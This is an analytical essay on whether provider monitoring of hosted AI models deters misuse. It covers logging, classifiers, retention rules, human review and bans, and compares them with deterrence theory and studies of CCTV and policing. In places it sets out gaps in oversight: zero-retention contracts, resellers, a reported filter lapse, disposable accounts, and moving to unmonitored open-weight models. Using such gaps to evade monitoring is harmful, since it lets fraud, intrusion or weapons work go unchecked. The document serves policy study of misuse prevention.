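# Does provider monitoring of hosted AI models deter misuse?

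## What providers can see, and what it means to deter

Provider monitoring is the logging, automated scanning and human review of prompts (users' written requests), outputs and account behaviour by the company that serves an AI model. It is possible because most people use the strongest models as hosted models, which they can reach only through servers run by the developer or another company. Every prompt and answer passes through those servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its use need not pass through a provider's servers.

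Companies monitor hosted models to find customers who use them for fraud, computer intrusion, weapons work or the sexual abuse of children. Monitoring deters such people only if they hold back for fear of the consequences, so a company could catch many offenders without deterring anyone. It could also frighten people away from its own service, only for them to switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. This matters when developers decide how to release a strong model, because publishing its parameters removes more protection if monitoring makes people give up than if it mostly sends them elsewhere.

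### One request through a hosted service

If someone opens a paid account and asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network to extort money, the request immediately leaves a record. OpenAI generates "abuse monitoring logs" for all use of its API, the interface that customers' software uses to call its models. The logs may contain the prompt, the response, and data derived from them, such as classifier scores.

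Classifiers are programs that rate text for signs of a prohibited use, and some of them run while the model is still answering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes classifiers that read the inputs and outputs of its stronger Claude models and block information needed to make chemical or biological weapons. The intervention can be milder for spam or malware. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. A refusal or block of this kind happens at the moment of the request, regardless of who sent it, and a would-be extortionist may get a useless answer and hear nothing more from the provider.

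Providers can also examine exchanges after they end. Offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because no user is waiting for them to finish. Even so, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had given offline monitoring less weight in its defences against chemical and biological misuse because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". It later moved the other way for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days since 9 June 2026, on the ground that espionage and extortion campaigns surface only when classifiers can analyse many requests together. The two decisions concern different threats and need not conflict, but they suggest that a user would find it hard to know what a company examines after the fact at any given time.

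Human review is rare and comes late in the process. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations of business customers affected by the June rule. An automated flag can lead to controlled access for a small set of approved reviewers, and the company records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that its investigators then work out what the actor was doing, by what methods and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They also take leads from outside partners and public sources. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), the company gives abusive actors internal designators, which let its staff follow an actor without necessarily having the legal name needed for an arrest.

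The investigators ban the accounts involved, use what they learned to improve the classifiers and, "when relevant", share it with governments, other threat-intelligence teams and the public. Banned users may appeal, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Sharing is useful because a banned user can try another company's model, a weakness of purely internal monitoring that de Mello Barreto (2025) stresses in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*. US law lets a provider give communications to the police in response to proper legal process, or in an emergency when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto finds no clear duty to report anything except child sexual abuse material, so an extortion attempt that threatens nobody's life may never reach the police.

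These steps affect the certainty of apprehension, which is the probability that an offender is identified and caught, as distinct from the size of the penalty. The probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers flag 80% of such requests, reviewers open half of the flags, and they ban every offender they find. The chance of a ban is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If investigators can identify half of those offenders by name and refer a tenth of the named ones to the police, the chance of a referral is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. In this example, someone who fears losing an account faces a much higher chance of the penalty they fear than someone who fears only prison.

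### How long the record lasts

An investigator can connect today's request with last week's only if the provider has kept last week's. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's developer documentation, the main retention rules for business and developer access in late 2026 were as follows:

| Arrangement | Normal retention of prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
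|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; their safety scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic API, zero-retention contract | None once the response has gone out | Flagged chats up to 2 years; anything the law requires |
| Anthropic's strongest models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors) | 30 days, on every platform | Eligible customers may hold the data themselves |
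| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Google Cloud | The cloud company's own rules; 30 days for the strongest models | The data stay with the cloud company |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Longer where the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API, approved for zero retention or modified monitoring | No customer content in the abuse logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse |

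When a user deletes a conversation from a consumer account, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*.

Providers still check for misuse under zero-retention contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI runs automated checks on each interaction. But the providers do not keep the interactions themselves, which makes some misuse harder to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that its existing checks for these customers judge every interaction separately, whereas some serious misuse becomes visible only when a system views several together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the same reason for ending zero retention on its strongest models, then offers large customers who could not accept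 the change a way to regain zero retention.

Both companies respond by separating scanning the data from holding it. Under Anthropic's scheme, the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage while automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to see anything. Under OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the company receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text, and can use that information to decide on enforcement. This may work well for a bank worried about its own employees, and the penalty those employees have to fear is probably dismissal. Flags sent to the customer are much less useful when the customer is the offender, so the scheme's effectiveness depends heavily on which customers the provider accepts.

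Resellers create another gap in what developers can see. The blocking classifiers still apply when a model is sold through a reseller, and Anthropic sends identical test prompts through its own service, Amazon's and Google's to check that all three block the same content. But Anthropic does not receive records in the same way. Where Amazon or Google is the data processor, Anthropic refers customers to that company's retention rules. When a business builds an application on a hosted model and sells it to the public, that business may be the only one that can see who typed a request. OpenAI makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

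Published rules can also differ from practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an eleven-month lapse. Such a lapse weakens blocking immediately, but it need not weaken deterrence as long as users believe the filters are running, because deterrence depends on what people expect.

### Open-weight models, watched and unwatched

When a model runs on a user's own machine, no company server logs the exchange and there is no account to ban. De Mello Barreto notes that anyone who wanted to see the exchange would have to obtain the device. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but the user can alter its parameters. Investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a seized computer.

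Many people who use open-weight models, however, send their prompts to a third-party host, a company that runs the model on its servers and charges for the use. Such a host can see as much as any provider of a hosted model. It can log and scan everything or keep nothing, and the model's developer ordinarily sees none of the traffic. Use of an open-weight model may therefore still be monitored. A company that only rents out the computer, leaving the customer to install the model, will usually know who paid but not what they asked. If a host logs prompts without telling anyone, the logs may help the police later, but they will not deter users who are unaware of them.

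The temptation to switch to an unmonitored model depends partly on the capability gap, meaning how much more useful the best hosted model is to an actor than the best open-weight one. People often express this gap as the number of months by which open-weight models lag. When the gap is wide, offenders who leave the monitored service give up useful capability, even if nobody is ever caught.

### Four effects that share a name

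Discussions of AI safeguards often use "deterrence" for anything that reduces misuse. At least four effects are in play, and they leave different traces. Suppose that 100 people each send a hosted model ten requests a month for help with malware, 1,000 requests in all, and that the model answers most of them. (The figures are again invented.)

Better filters make the model refuse more requests, but they don't deter the people sending them. If the same 1,000 requests arrive next month and the model answers only 50, the senders are as willing to ask as before but get fewer answers.

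Bans stop misuse by cutting off access rather than by persuading people to stop, an effect called incapacitation. If 100 people each send 10 harmful requests and the provider bans 40 of them, the total falls from 1,000 to 600 even though no one chose to stop. New accounts that behave like the banned ones would suggest that the banned people still want to misuse the model.

Specific deterrence occurs when a person who has been caught chooses not to try again. After a ban, the provider can't tell from activity on its service whether someone has been deterred or is only locked out. The effect would be clearer if the provider warned the 40 people and left their accounts open. If 15 of them stopped while comparable people who received no warning continued, the warning would be the likely reason.

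In general deterrence, people who have not been caught refrain from misuse because they expect to be caught and punished. In this example, the provider announces that it reviews logs and reports offenders, and changes nothing else. The next month, only 70 of the 100 people send requests, and the total number of requests falls to 700.

That last figure is the most likely to mislead. Of the 30 people who have gone quiet, 20 may be putting the same requests to an open-weight model. This is called displacement, where misuse moves to another account, provider, access route or model instead of ending. The provider's log looks the same whether 20 people moved or none did. Some of the 30 may still be using the service but have become harder to recognise. The announcement might also discourage misuse on a rival service that has announced nothing, in which case the first provider's log would understate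 the effect. This is called diffusion of benefits, where a control reduces offending beyond the place or service it covers.

Claims that monitoring deters misuse seldom come with figures. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In entry AML.M0024, MITRE advises organisations to log the inputs and outputs of the models they deploy, and adds that logging "can discourage adversaries who want to remain undetected from utilizing AI resources". The entry lists no references, like those for many other defences in the catalogue. The claim is plausible, but it applies only to adversaries who want to stay hidden. It also implies only that they will avoid the logged system, which they could do by moving the same work to another model.

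### The comparison that would answer the question

A proper test would start with people of similar intentions, skill and means. It would randomly assign some to a service they know is monitored and the rest to one they know is not. Both groups would need the same model and filters, or differences in refusals would affect the result. The researchers would track everyone's use of every model, including models on their own machines.

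Let *H* be the number of people who misuse the hosted service and *E* the number who misuse only something else, with the subscript 1 for the monitored group and 0 for the unmonitored one. For groups of equal size, the number whom monitoring makes give up is

*D* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) − (*E*₁ − *E*₀).

If nobody in the unmonitored group misuses only another model, the figures above give *D* = (100 − 70) − (20 − 0) = 10. A provider that can count only *H* would report 30.

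No published trial appears to have made this comparison for AI misuse. People planning a crime do not enrol in studies, no ethics board would readily let researchers watch them carry it out, and use on a private machine is almost impossible to observe. The providers' own rules create some accidental comparisons, but none is good. Customers with zero-retention contracts are businesses that the provider has approved, so they differ from other users in much more than monitoring. Anthropic's June 2026 rule tightened retention only for new and stronger models, so the model changed along with the monitoring. Its exemptions from the blocking classifiers are a closer test, since they remove refusal while the company continues to monitor the exempt users. But the company vets these users by hand, and they include staff at a large life sciences firm, which can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and government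 users with security clearances, so they are a poor sample of the people monitoring is meant to deter.

Researchers have to rely on other evidence, and each kind lacks some part of the design. Studies of policing can compare places with and without extra enforcement, but the offences are burglary or assault rather than AI misuse. Online experiments can vary what participants know about surveillance, though the participants usually have no serious crime in mind. When the authorities close an illegal market, researchers can sometimes follow buyers and sellers to the next one, but they learn more about displacement than about fear. Providers' reports and offenders' messages concern AI misuse, but they have no comparison group.

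## What deterrence theory predicts

Without a trial of monitoring, the main reason to expect it to deter anyone is deterrence theory, which treats crime as a choice between options. The theory dates from the eighteenth century but needs only a few changes to cover someone deciding which AI model to ask for help with a fraud. With those changes, it predicts that the same monitoring will lead some people to stop their misuse, some to continue it on hosted models and others to switch to open-weight models.

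### Crime as a choice

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Cesare Beccaria argued that a punishment is sufficient when its harm to the offender, allowing for how certain it is, outweighs the good they expect from the crime. He thought certainty mattered more than severity, since people fear a small penalty they cannot avoid more than a terrible one they hope to escape.

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), put the idea into a formula that he had first published in 1968. A person offends if they expect more utility from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. If *Y* is the income from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, *f* is the punishment expressed in money and *p* is the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

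*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

*The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) compares committing a crime to buying a lottery ticket. The offender gets either the whole gain or the gain minus the punishment, and must decide beforehand whether the gamble is worth taking.

Becker showed that the formula supports Beccaria's view that certainty deters more than severity only for offenders who like risk. For those indifferent to risk, halving *p* and doubling *f* changes nothing. For those who dislike it, Durlauf and Nagin find that a rare long sentence deters more than a frequent short one when the average punishment is the same. Studies of policing mostly favour Beccaria, but nobody has established that their findings carry over to AI misuse.

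Becker's account already allows for displacement. In a footnote, he makes the number of offences of one kind depend partly on the risks and punishments for competing offences. Beccaria had similarly noticed that very severe punishments lead people to commit further crimes to escape the penalty for the first.

Becker also explained why governments might prefer to catch few people and punish them harshly, because police and courts cost money while a heavier fine costs almost nothing extra. A provider doesn't have that option because courts and employers decide most of what happens to an offender, but it can raise the probability of detection.

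### From a logged prompt to a penalty

The criminologist Daniel Nagin writes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of punishment is the product of the conditional probabilities of apprehension, charge, conviction and sentencing. He argues that almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns apprehension. The steps also have different consequences for the offender, so equal changes in the probability of two steps may not deter equally.

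For a hosted model, the chain has six steps:

1. The provider keeps a log of the exchange.
2. A classifier flags the misuse.
3. A reviewer examines the flag.
4. The provider acts against the account.
5. Someone ties the account to a person.
6. A court, employer or other authority penalises that person.

The first four probabilities multiply to give the chance of a ban, and all six to give the chance of a personal penalty. (Where a company bans automatically, the third is simply 1.)

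Suppose the first four probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, which gives a 30% chance of a ban. If someone then identifies half of the banned users, and the authorities penalise a fifth of those, the chance of a personal penalty is 3%. If an offender loses 1 unit from the ban and 390 from the personal penalty, the expected loss from one attempt is 0.3 × 1 + 0.03 × 390 = 12, the same as a 30% chance of losing 40.

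Almost all of that cost comes from the last two steps, where the provider has the least control. If nobody identified or penalised banned users, it would fall from 12 to 0.3. Improving the classifier to flag 90% of misuse instead of 80% would raise it only to 13.5, whereas doubling the share of identified offenders who are penalised would raise it to 23.7.

The comparison with policing is imperfect because a provider that detects misuse has only an account, not a person in custody. The nearest equivalent of apprehension is therefore the fifth step, and a classifier's detection rate is a poor measure of it.

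### Three actors with three options

Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, write the offender's decision in a form that is easier to adapt. A target is worth attacking if

*G* − *p*ₐ · *p*ₛ · *S* − *C* > *K*,

where *G* is the gain, *p*ₐ the probability of apprehension, *p*ₛ the probability of a sanction once apprehended, *S* the cost of the sanction and *C* all other costs. *K* is the least profit the offender will accept, and it is higher for people with good legal alternatives.

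Someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime has a further option, which is to run an open-weight model on their own machine. If *K* is zero, the payoffs are:

- hosted model: *V*ₕ − *c*ₕ − *p* · *s*
- open-weight model: *V*ₒ − *c*ₒ
- abstaining: 0

*V* is what the help is worth to the actor, after any refusals, and *c* is the money, time and learning needed to get it. The monitoring term combines *p*, the chance of a sanction as the actor sees it, with *s*, the size of that sanction. This term doesn't apply to an open-weight model run on a private machine.

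The table applies this to three hypothetical actors, with invented figures. The last column shows the highest chance of a sanction each actor would accept before leaving the hosted model.

| Actor | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Choice | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 − 1 − 0.3 × 40 = −3 | 6 − 7 = −1 | Abstains | 22.5% |
| Professional with disposable accounts | 50 − 1 − 0.1 × 40 = 45 | 30 − 5 = 25 | Stays | 60% |
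| Group for which exposure is very costly | 50 − 1 − 0.1 × 400 = 9 | 30 − 5 = 25 | Moves | 6% |
| Novice, once open-weight models are easier to run | 10 − 1 − 0.3 × 40 = −3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Moves | 12.5% |

Without monitoring, all of them would use the hosted model. With monitoring, the professional still uses it because a new account is cheap and the better model is worth the small risk. The exposure-averse group faces the same 10% risk but has ten times as much to lose, so it switches to a weaker open-weight model. It would return to the hosted model, which it values at 50, only if it valued the open-weight model at less than 14. A very large capability gap could therefore keep even this group on a monitored service.

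Monitoring deters only the novice, and that depends on the cost of running an open-weight model, which the provider does not control. When that cost falls from 7 to 2, the novice switches to an open-weight model instead of giving up, but the provider's logs would look the same in both cases.

Criminologists have a related idea, "familiarity decay", that displacement becomes less likely the less an offender knows about the alternatives. Barnes takes it from the work of John Eck in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*. *Displacement*, a review of displacement studies, adds that offenders move most readily to crimes with a similar structure. Both points suggest that the novice's main obstacle is getting an open-weight model running, since typing requests into it is much like using a hosted model. The obstacle may also be temporary. Barnes warns that prevention which forces only small changes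 on offenders can widen their repertoire. Similarly, a novice who has learned to run a model privately will find it easier next time.

Refusals enter the calculation differently from monitoring because a better filter lowers *V*ₕ. A user may leave because the answers are useless, without fearing punishment. Nagin and his co-authors would count some of this as deterrence. They describe police on patrol as "sentinels", who discourage crime by making it look unlikely to succeed, and they think this role deters more crime than arrests do. If AI misuse works the same way, filters that users know about could discourage more of it than bans, but they would also make an unfiltered open-weight model relatively more attractive.

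The same authors give a reason not to judge monitoring by the number of bans, which is that police can look less competent when they deter more crime. In one of their examples, offenders attack targets only if the risk of being caught is at most 40%, and the police solve 30% of crimes. The police then raise the risk above 40% for every target where it was between 30% and 40%. Crime falls by more than half, but the share of crimes solved drops to 22.5%, because offenders now attack only targets with a risk below 30%.

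A provider that deterred every novice might similarly be left with only hard-to-catch professionals. Bans can also rise without deterring anyone. If a professional's risk of being caught rose from 10% to 50%, the hosted model would still be worth 29 to them, compared with 25 for the alternative, so the provider would issue many more bans without deterring any professionals.

### When moving does more harm than staying

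Displacement need not cancel the benefit of a control. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls displacement "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and "malign" when it makes matters worse. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one district but displaces 50 to the next, the total still falls by 50.

For AI, the result depends partly on what the provider could have done about the people who left. Let *h*ₕ be the harm an actor would do with the hosted model if nobody intervened, and *h*ₒ the harm the same actor would do with an open-weight one. If the provider interrupts a share *b* of the hosted harm, by closing accounts in time or warning victims, then (1 − *b*)*h*ₕ remains. It can interrupt none of the harm done on a private machine. Moving is therefore worse than staying when

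*h*ₒ > (1 − *b*)*h*ₕ.

Suppose an actor would do 10 units of harm with a hosted model if the provider didn't interfere (*h*ₕ = 10), the provider can stop 40% of that harm (*b* = 0.4), and the actor would do 7 units with an open-weight model (*h*ₒ = 7). The actor then does 6 units of harm by staying on the hosted model and 7 by switching. Switching increases harm because the open-weight model's lower usefulness for the crime reduces harm by only 30%, less than the provider's interference does. If the provider could stop less than 30% of the harm, switching would reduce it.

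This condition compares an actor who stays under monitoring with one who leaves because of it, so it doesn't show that monitoring is worse than no monitoring. With no interruptions, *b* is zero, and moving to an open-weight model does more harm only if the actor can do more damage with it than with the hosted model. That is possible if the hosted model refuses most requests, but less likely if the hosted model is much more capable.

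The net effect also depends on how many people give up. In the example, each person who moves to an open-weight model adds 1 unit of harm, while each person who gives up removes the 6 units they would otherwise have caused. If everyone were equally dangerous, monitoring would break even when six people moved for each one it deterred, but they are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Those with the most to lose from exposure may be well-organised groups planning serious attacks. If each group can do ten times as much harm as a novice, each one that moves adds 10 units, and it takes nearly two deterred novices to offset that.

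### Announced and quiet monitoring

To deter misuse, a provider has to tell users that it monitors for it, but the announcement may drive away people the provider could otherwise have observed and interrupted. Undisclosed monitoring keeps them on the service, where investigators can learn their methods and improve the classifiers, but it does not deter anyone.

The choice between quiet and announced monitoring can be close. Suppose each of the three actors would do 10 units of harm with the hosted model and 7 with an open-weight one, and the provider can interrupt 40% of hosted harm. Under quiet monitoring all three stay, and the remaining harm is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. After an announcement the novice abstains, the professional stays and the exposure-averse group moves to an open-weight model, so the remaining harm falls to 0 + 6 + 7 = 13.

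Once open-weight models become easier to run, the novice switches to one too, and the total after an announcement is 7 + 6 + 7 = 20. Quiet monitoring is now better, even though the provider's methods and the novice's intentions are the same as before. These totals leave out whatever investigators learn from watching, which would further favor quiet monitoring.

Economists have studied the same problem in household security. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, contrasts iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. A burglar can see the bars and go next door, so they protect the owner partly by shifting burglaries to the neighbours. The safe reduces what a burglar can take, but it does not stop the burglar from choosing that house because it can't be seen from the street.

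If every household buys a safe, however, burglary pays less everywhere, and some burglars give up. Shavell concludes that households acting alone will buy fewer hidden precautions than would be best for all potential victims, and may buy too many or too few visible ones. *Individual protection against property crime* likewise associates visible protection with harm to others and finds that hidden protection deters crime overall. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* uses the example of Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. Installing Lojack does not make that car less likely to be stolen, so any overall fall in car theft mostly benefits other people.

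AI companies may face similar incentives. A provider benefits from conspicuous monitoring if the monitoring drives offenders to a competitor, even if total misuse stays the same. If every provider monitored, misusing any hosted model would become less rewarding, and some people might stop. But people who want to misuse AI could still download a model that no provider monitors, whereas the burglars in Shavell's example have no unprotected houses left to rob once every house has a safe.

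In Shavell's analysis, hidden precautions deter thieves only because thieves know from long experience how common such precautions are. Beccaria made the same point when he wrote that people regulate their conduct "by the repeated impression of evils they know". Bans may gradually teach users how likely they are to be caught, since Nagin and colleagues cite two studies in which people who had been arrested raised their estimate of the risk. Providers also publish their logging rules, so they can't really keep monitoring completely secret. They can disclose that they monitor without revealing what their classifiers detect.

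How much a provider should disclose also depends on how much it can examine. The novice leaves only when the perceived risk exceeds 22.5%. A provider with enough staff to create an average risk of 15% deters no novices if it spreads the effort evenly. If it instead creates a 30% risk for half of the possible uses, say chemistry and malware, and tells people which half, it deters novices from those uses. If it doesn't tell them which half, they would again perceive the 15% average, which is too low to deter them.

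Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, reaches a similar conclusion about school exams by comparing them with speed enforcement. Incentives have to be concentrated on people who find it hard to respond, and for students who struggle this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. A company that could sustain an average risk of 25% would do better to keep its priorities secret, because the novice would then avoid every use.

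Enforcers can also concentrate effort in time. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd show that intermittent bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. A provider could similarly announce periods of closer review, though patient offenders might wait until each period ended (displacement in time).

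### Objections and replies

Many offenders do not calculate anything like the payoffs above. Becker denied that his approach needed perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation", and Nagin and his colleagues assume only that offenders do some conscious weighing of costs and benefits. Durlauf and Nagin argue that researchers can explain most apparent failures of the theory by changing their assumptions about what offenders believe and want, while still treating crime as a choice.

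That defence makes the theory more realistic but less informative, since almost any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and wants. Nagin, Solow and Lum concede that researchers are unlikely to be able to estimate the quantities in their version. The defence also does little to explain the most impulsive cases. Someone who types a threat in a rage is probably not thinking about what a reviewer will do next week, so an immediate refusal is more likely to stop them than the prospect of a ban.

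People committed to a cause may be hard to deter because they value success enormously (a high *V*) or care little about punishment (a low *s*). They can still be quite sensitive to which method is most likely to succeed. Barnes cites the suggestion that airport metal detectors displaced terrorism from hijacking to other activities. If the same holds for AI misuse, monitoring would more often lead such people to change their tools than to change their plans.

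Offenders may also misjudge the risk. In the formula, *p* is the risk the offender perceives, so the provider has to influence beliefs as well as detect misuse. A novice who guesses 10% when the true risk is 30% will go ahead, and the provider may well ban an offender it could have deterred. A professional who wrongly believes the risk is 70% will move to an open-weight model, and the provider can no longer monitor someone it had little chance of deterring.

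A ban is a very small sanction, and this seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Nagin stresses that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. If a ban reduces the novice's payoff by 1 unit and nothing else happens, the hosted model is worth 10 − 1 − 0.3 = 8.7, and the novice carries on.

Some bans have worse consequences than that. A programmer may lose an account needed for work, or an employer may find out why it was closed. Nagin draws on the idea of "fear of arrest", the dread of losing one's reputation, friends or job, which can follow an arrest even without a conviction. But such losses depend on the account being tied to the user's real identity. A ban on a disposable account doesn't harm its user's reputation and mainly makes the user buy another one. If a replacement costs 5 units and 30% of attempts end in a ban, that adds an average of 1.5 units to the cost of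 each attempt, which would deter only people who had little to gain from the hosted model.

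## What studies of policing and surveillance found

Most tests of deterrence theory concern street crime and theft. They give more support to Beccaria's emphasis on the certainty of punishment than to long sentences, and they suggest that surveillance can reduce crime modestly without most of it moving elsewhere. Whether AI providers can expect the same depends on why surveillance reduced crime in streets and car parks.

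### Certainty and severity

Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the criminal justice system as a whole deters a great deal of crime, but thought this finding was of limited use to policymakers. Nobody is proposing to abolish punishment, so policymakers need to know how much more crime an additional measure would deter. Similarly, evidence that monitoring deters some AI misuse would not show whether a provider could deter more by doubling its reviewers.

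Longer prison sentences usually add little deterrence. In his 2017 review, Nagin picks out five convincing studies. One, by Helland and Tabarrok, examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony can bring 25 years or more in prison. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Another, by Raphael and Ludwig, found no apparent effect from the longer federal sentences that prosecutors sought for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.

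Two of the studies use the jump in penalties when young people become subject to adult courts. Lee and McCrary found that the sudden fall in offending at age 18 in Florida was so small that it could easily be chance. Hjalmarsson found that young men's own estimates of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, but found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

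The fifth study had a very different result. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, and found that the threat of imminent and almost certain jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.

The evidence on police numbers is more consistent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply. Klick and Tabarrok studied terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., which brought perhaps 50% more police to the area around the National Mall for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. They found that crime fell significantly during the alerts. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economics literature, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity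 of punishment.

In Denmark, fraud rose less than robbery when the police disappeared, presumably because visible patrols had done little to prevent it. This is less encouraging for AI providers, because much AI misuse is closer to fraud than to robbery.

Nagin also finds only limited evidence that police deter crime by catching more offenders after the fact. Studies found no increase in arrests when police responded faster, perhaps because most people call the police well after the crime. Better investigations probably also add little to the risk of arrest. A provider's review of logs days later is more like an investigation than like the "sentinel" patrols that Nagin credits with most deterrence.

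Even where the certainty of punishment matters, its effect may be weak. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks perceived certainty first, speed second and severity last as deterrents, but cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. Tyler also reports Paternoster's suggestion that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. If that threshold applied to AI misuse, the 3% chance of a personal penalty in the earlier example would deter almost nobody. The 30% chance of a ban would just reach the threshold, but a ban does most offenders very little harm.

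### Cameras that someone watches

CCTV is probably the closest physical equivalent to provider monitoring, since it can record everything, whether or not anyone watches the footage. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of evaluations that compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in areas with and without them. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) sets out the main results. A relative effect of 1 means that crime changed equally in both kinds of area, and a higher number means that it fell more, or rose less, in the areas with cameras.

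| Schemes or outcome | Relative effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 76 evaluations | 1.14 | 1.07–1.22 |
| Staff watching live pictures (54) | 1.17 | 1.08–1.27 |
| Recording only | 1.02 | 0.95–1.08 |
| Cameras with no other measure (36) | 1.08 | 0.99–1.18 |
| Cameras with several other measures (14) | 1.51 | 1.22–1.88 |
| Car parks (8) | 1.59 | 1.05–2.39 |
| Violent crime (29) | 1.05 | 0.95–1.16 |

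Gaffney and colleagues convert the overall figure into a fall in crime of about 10%. The cameras that only recorded had no detectable effect, which suggests that providers may not deter people merely by keeping logs.

The comparison between watched and unwatched cameras has several weaknesses, however. None of the 34 British evaluations involved cameras known to be passive, and British schemes had larger effects overall (1.26), so some of the apparent benefit of live monitoring may come from other features of those schemes. Staff who watch live pictures can also send for the police, so arrests as well as fear of being caught may reduce crime. Gaffney and colleagues gave the review a low rating on a standard checklist of methods, and results varied widely between schemes.

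The effect of cameras used alone fell just short of statistical significance, and Piza and colleagues advise against using them as a stand-alone measure. It is also uncertain where cameras work best. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* describes a 2017 review by Alexandrie, limited to seven randomised or natural experiments. That review found that crime fell by 24–28% in public streets and urban subway stations but not in parking facilities, where Piza and colleagues had found the largest effect.

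Monitoring is of limited use if the people doing it cannot act on what they see. Gill and Spriggs studied 13 English CCTV projects and found that control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Operators in those rooms who saw a crime in progress could only call the public emergency number, and their calls received no priority. An AI company's reviewers may be in a similar position when they find a fraud they cannot stop themselves.

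### Patrols and displaced crime

Police can also concentrate on "hot spots", the few places where much of a city's crime occurs. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose some of the city's hot spots to receive about twice the usual patrols, and crime calls there fell by 6–13% relative to the others.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot spots policing, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime. The average effect was small, and smaller in the randomised trials, but it remained statistically significant. Crime in the surrounding areas was more likely to fall than to rise, but Braga and colleagues also cite recent studies that found no effect, an increase in crime, and modest displacement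 of crime to other areas. Only about 40% of the hot-spot studies reported any analysis of displacement.

The most often cited counts of displacement come from Guerette and Bower (2017), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, a review that first appeared in 2009. It covers 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Many evaluations looked for displacement in several ways, which gave more than 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown:

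| What might change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactics | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The overall balance between displacement and diffusion depends on the first row. The other four rows together show displacement in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one is closest to a change of tactics, because the person changes tools but keeps the same offence and often the same victim. Only 49 observations cover changes of tactics, and in those displacement was nearly twice as common as diffusion.

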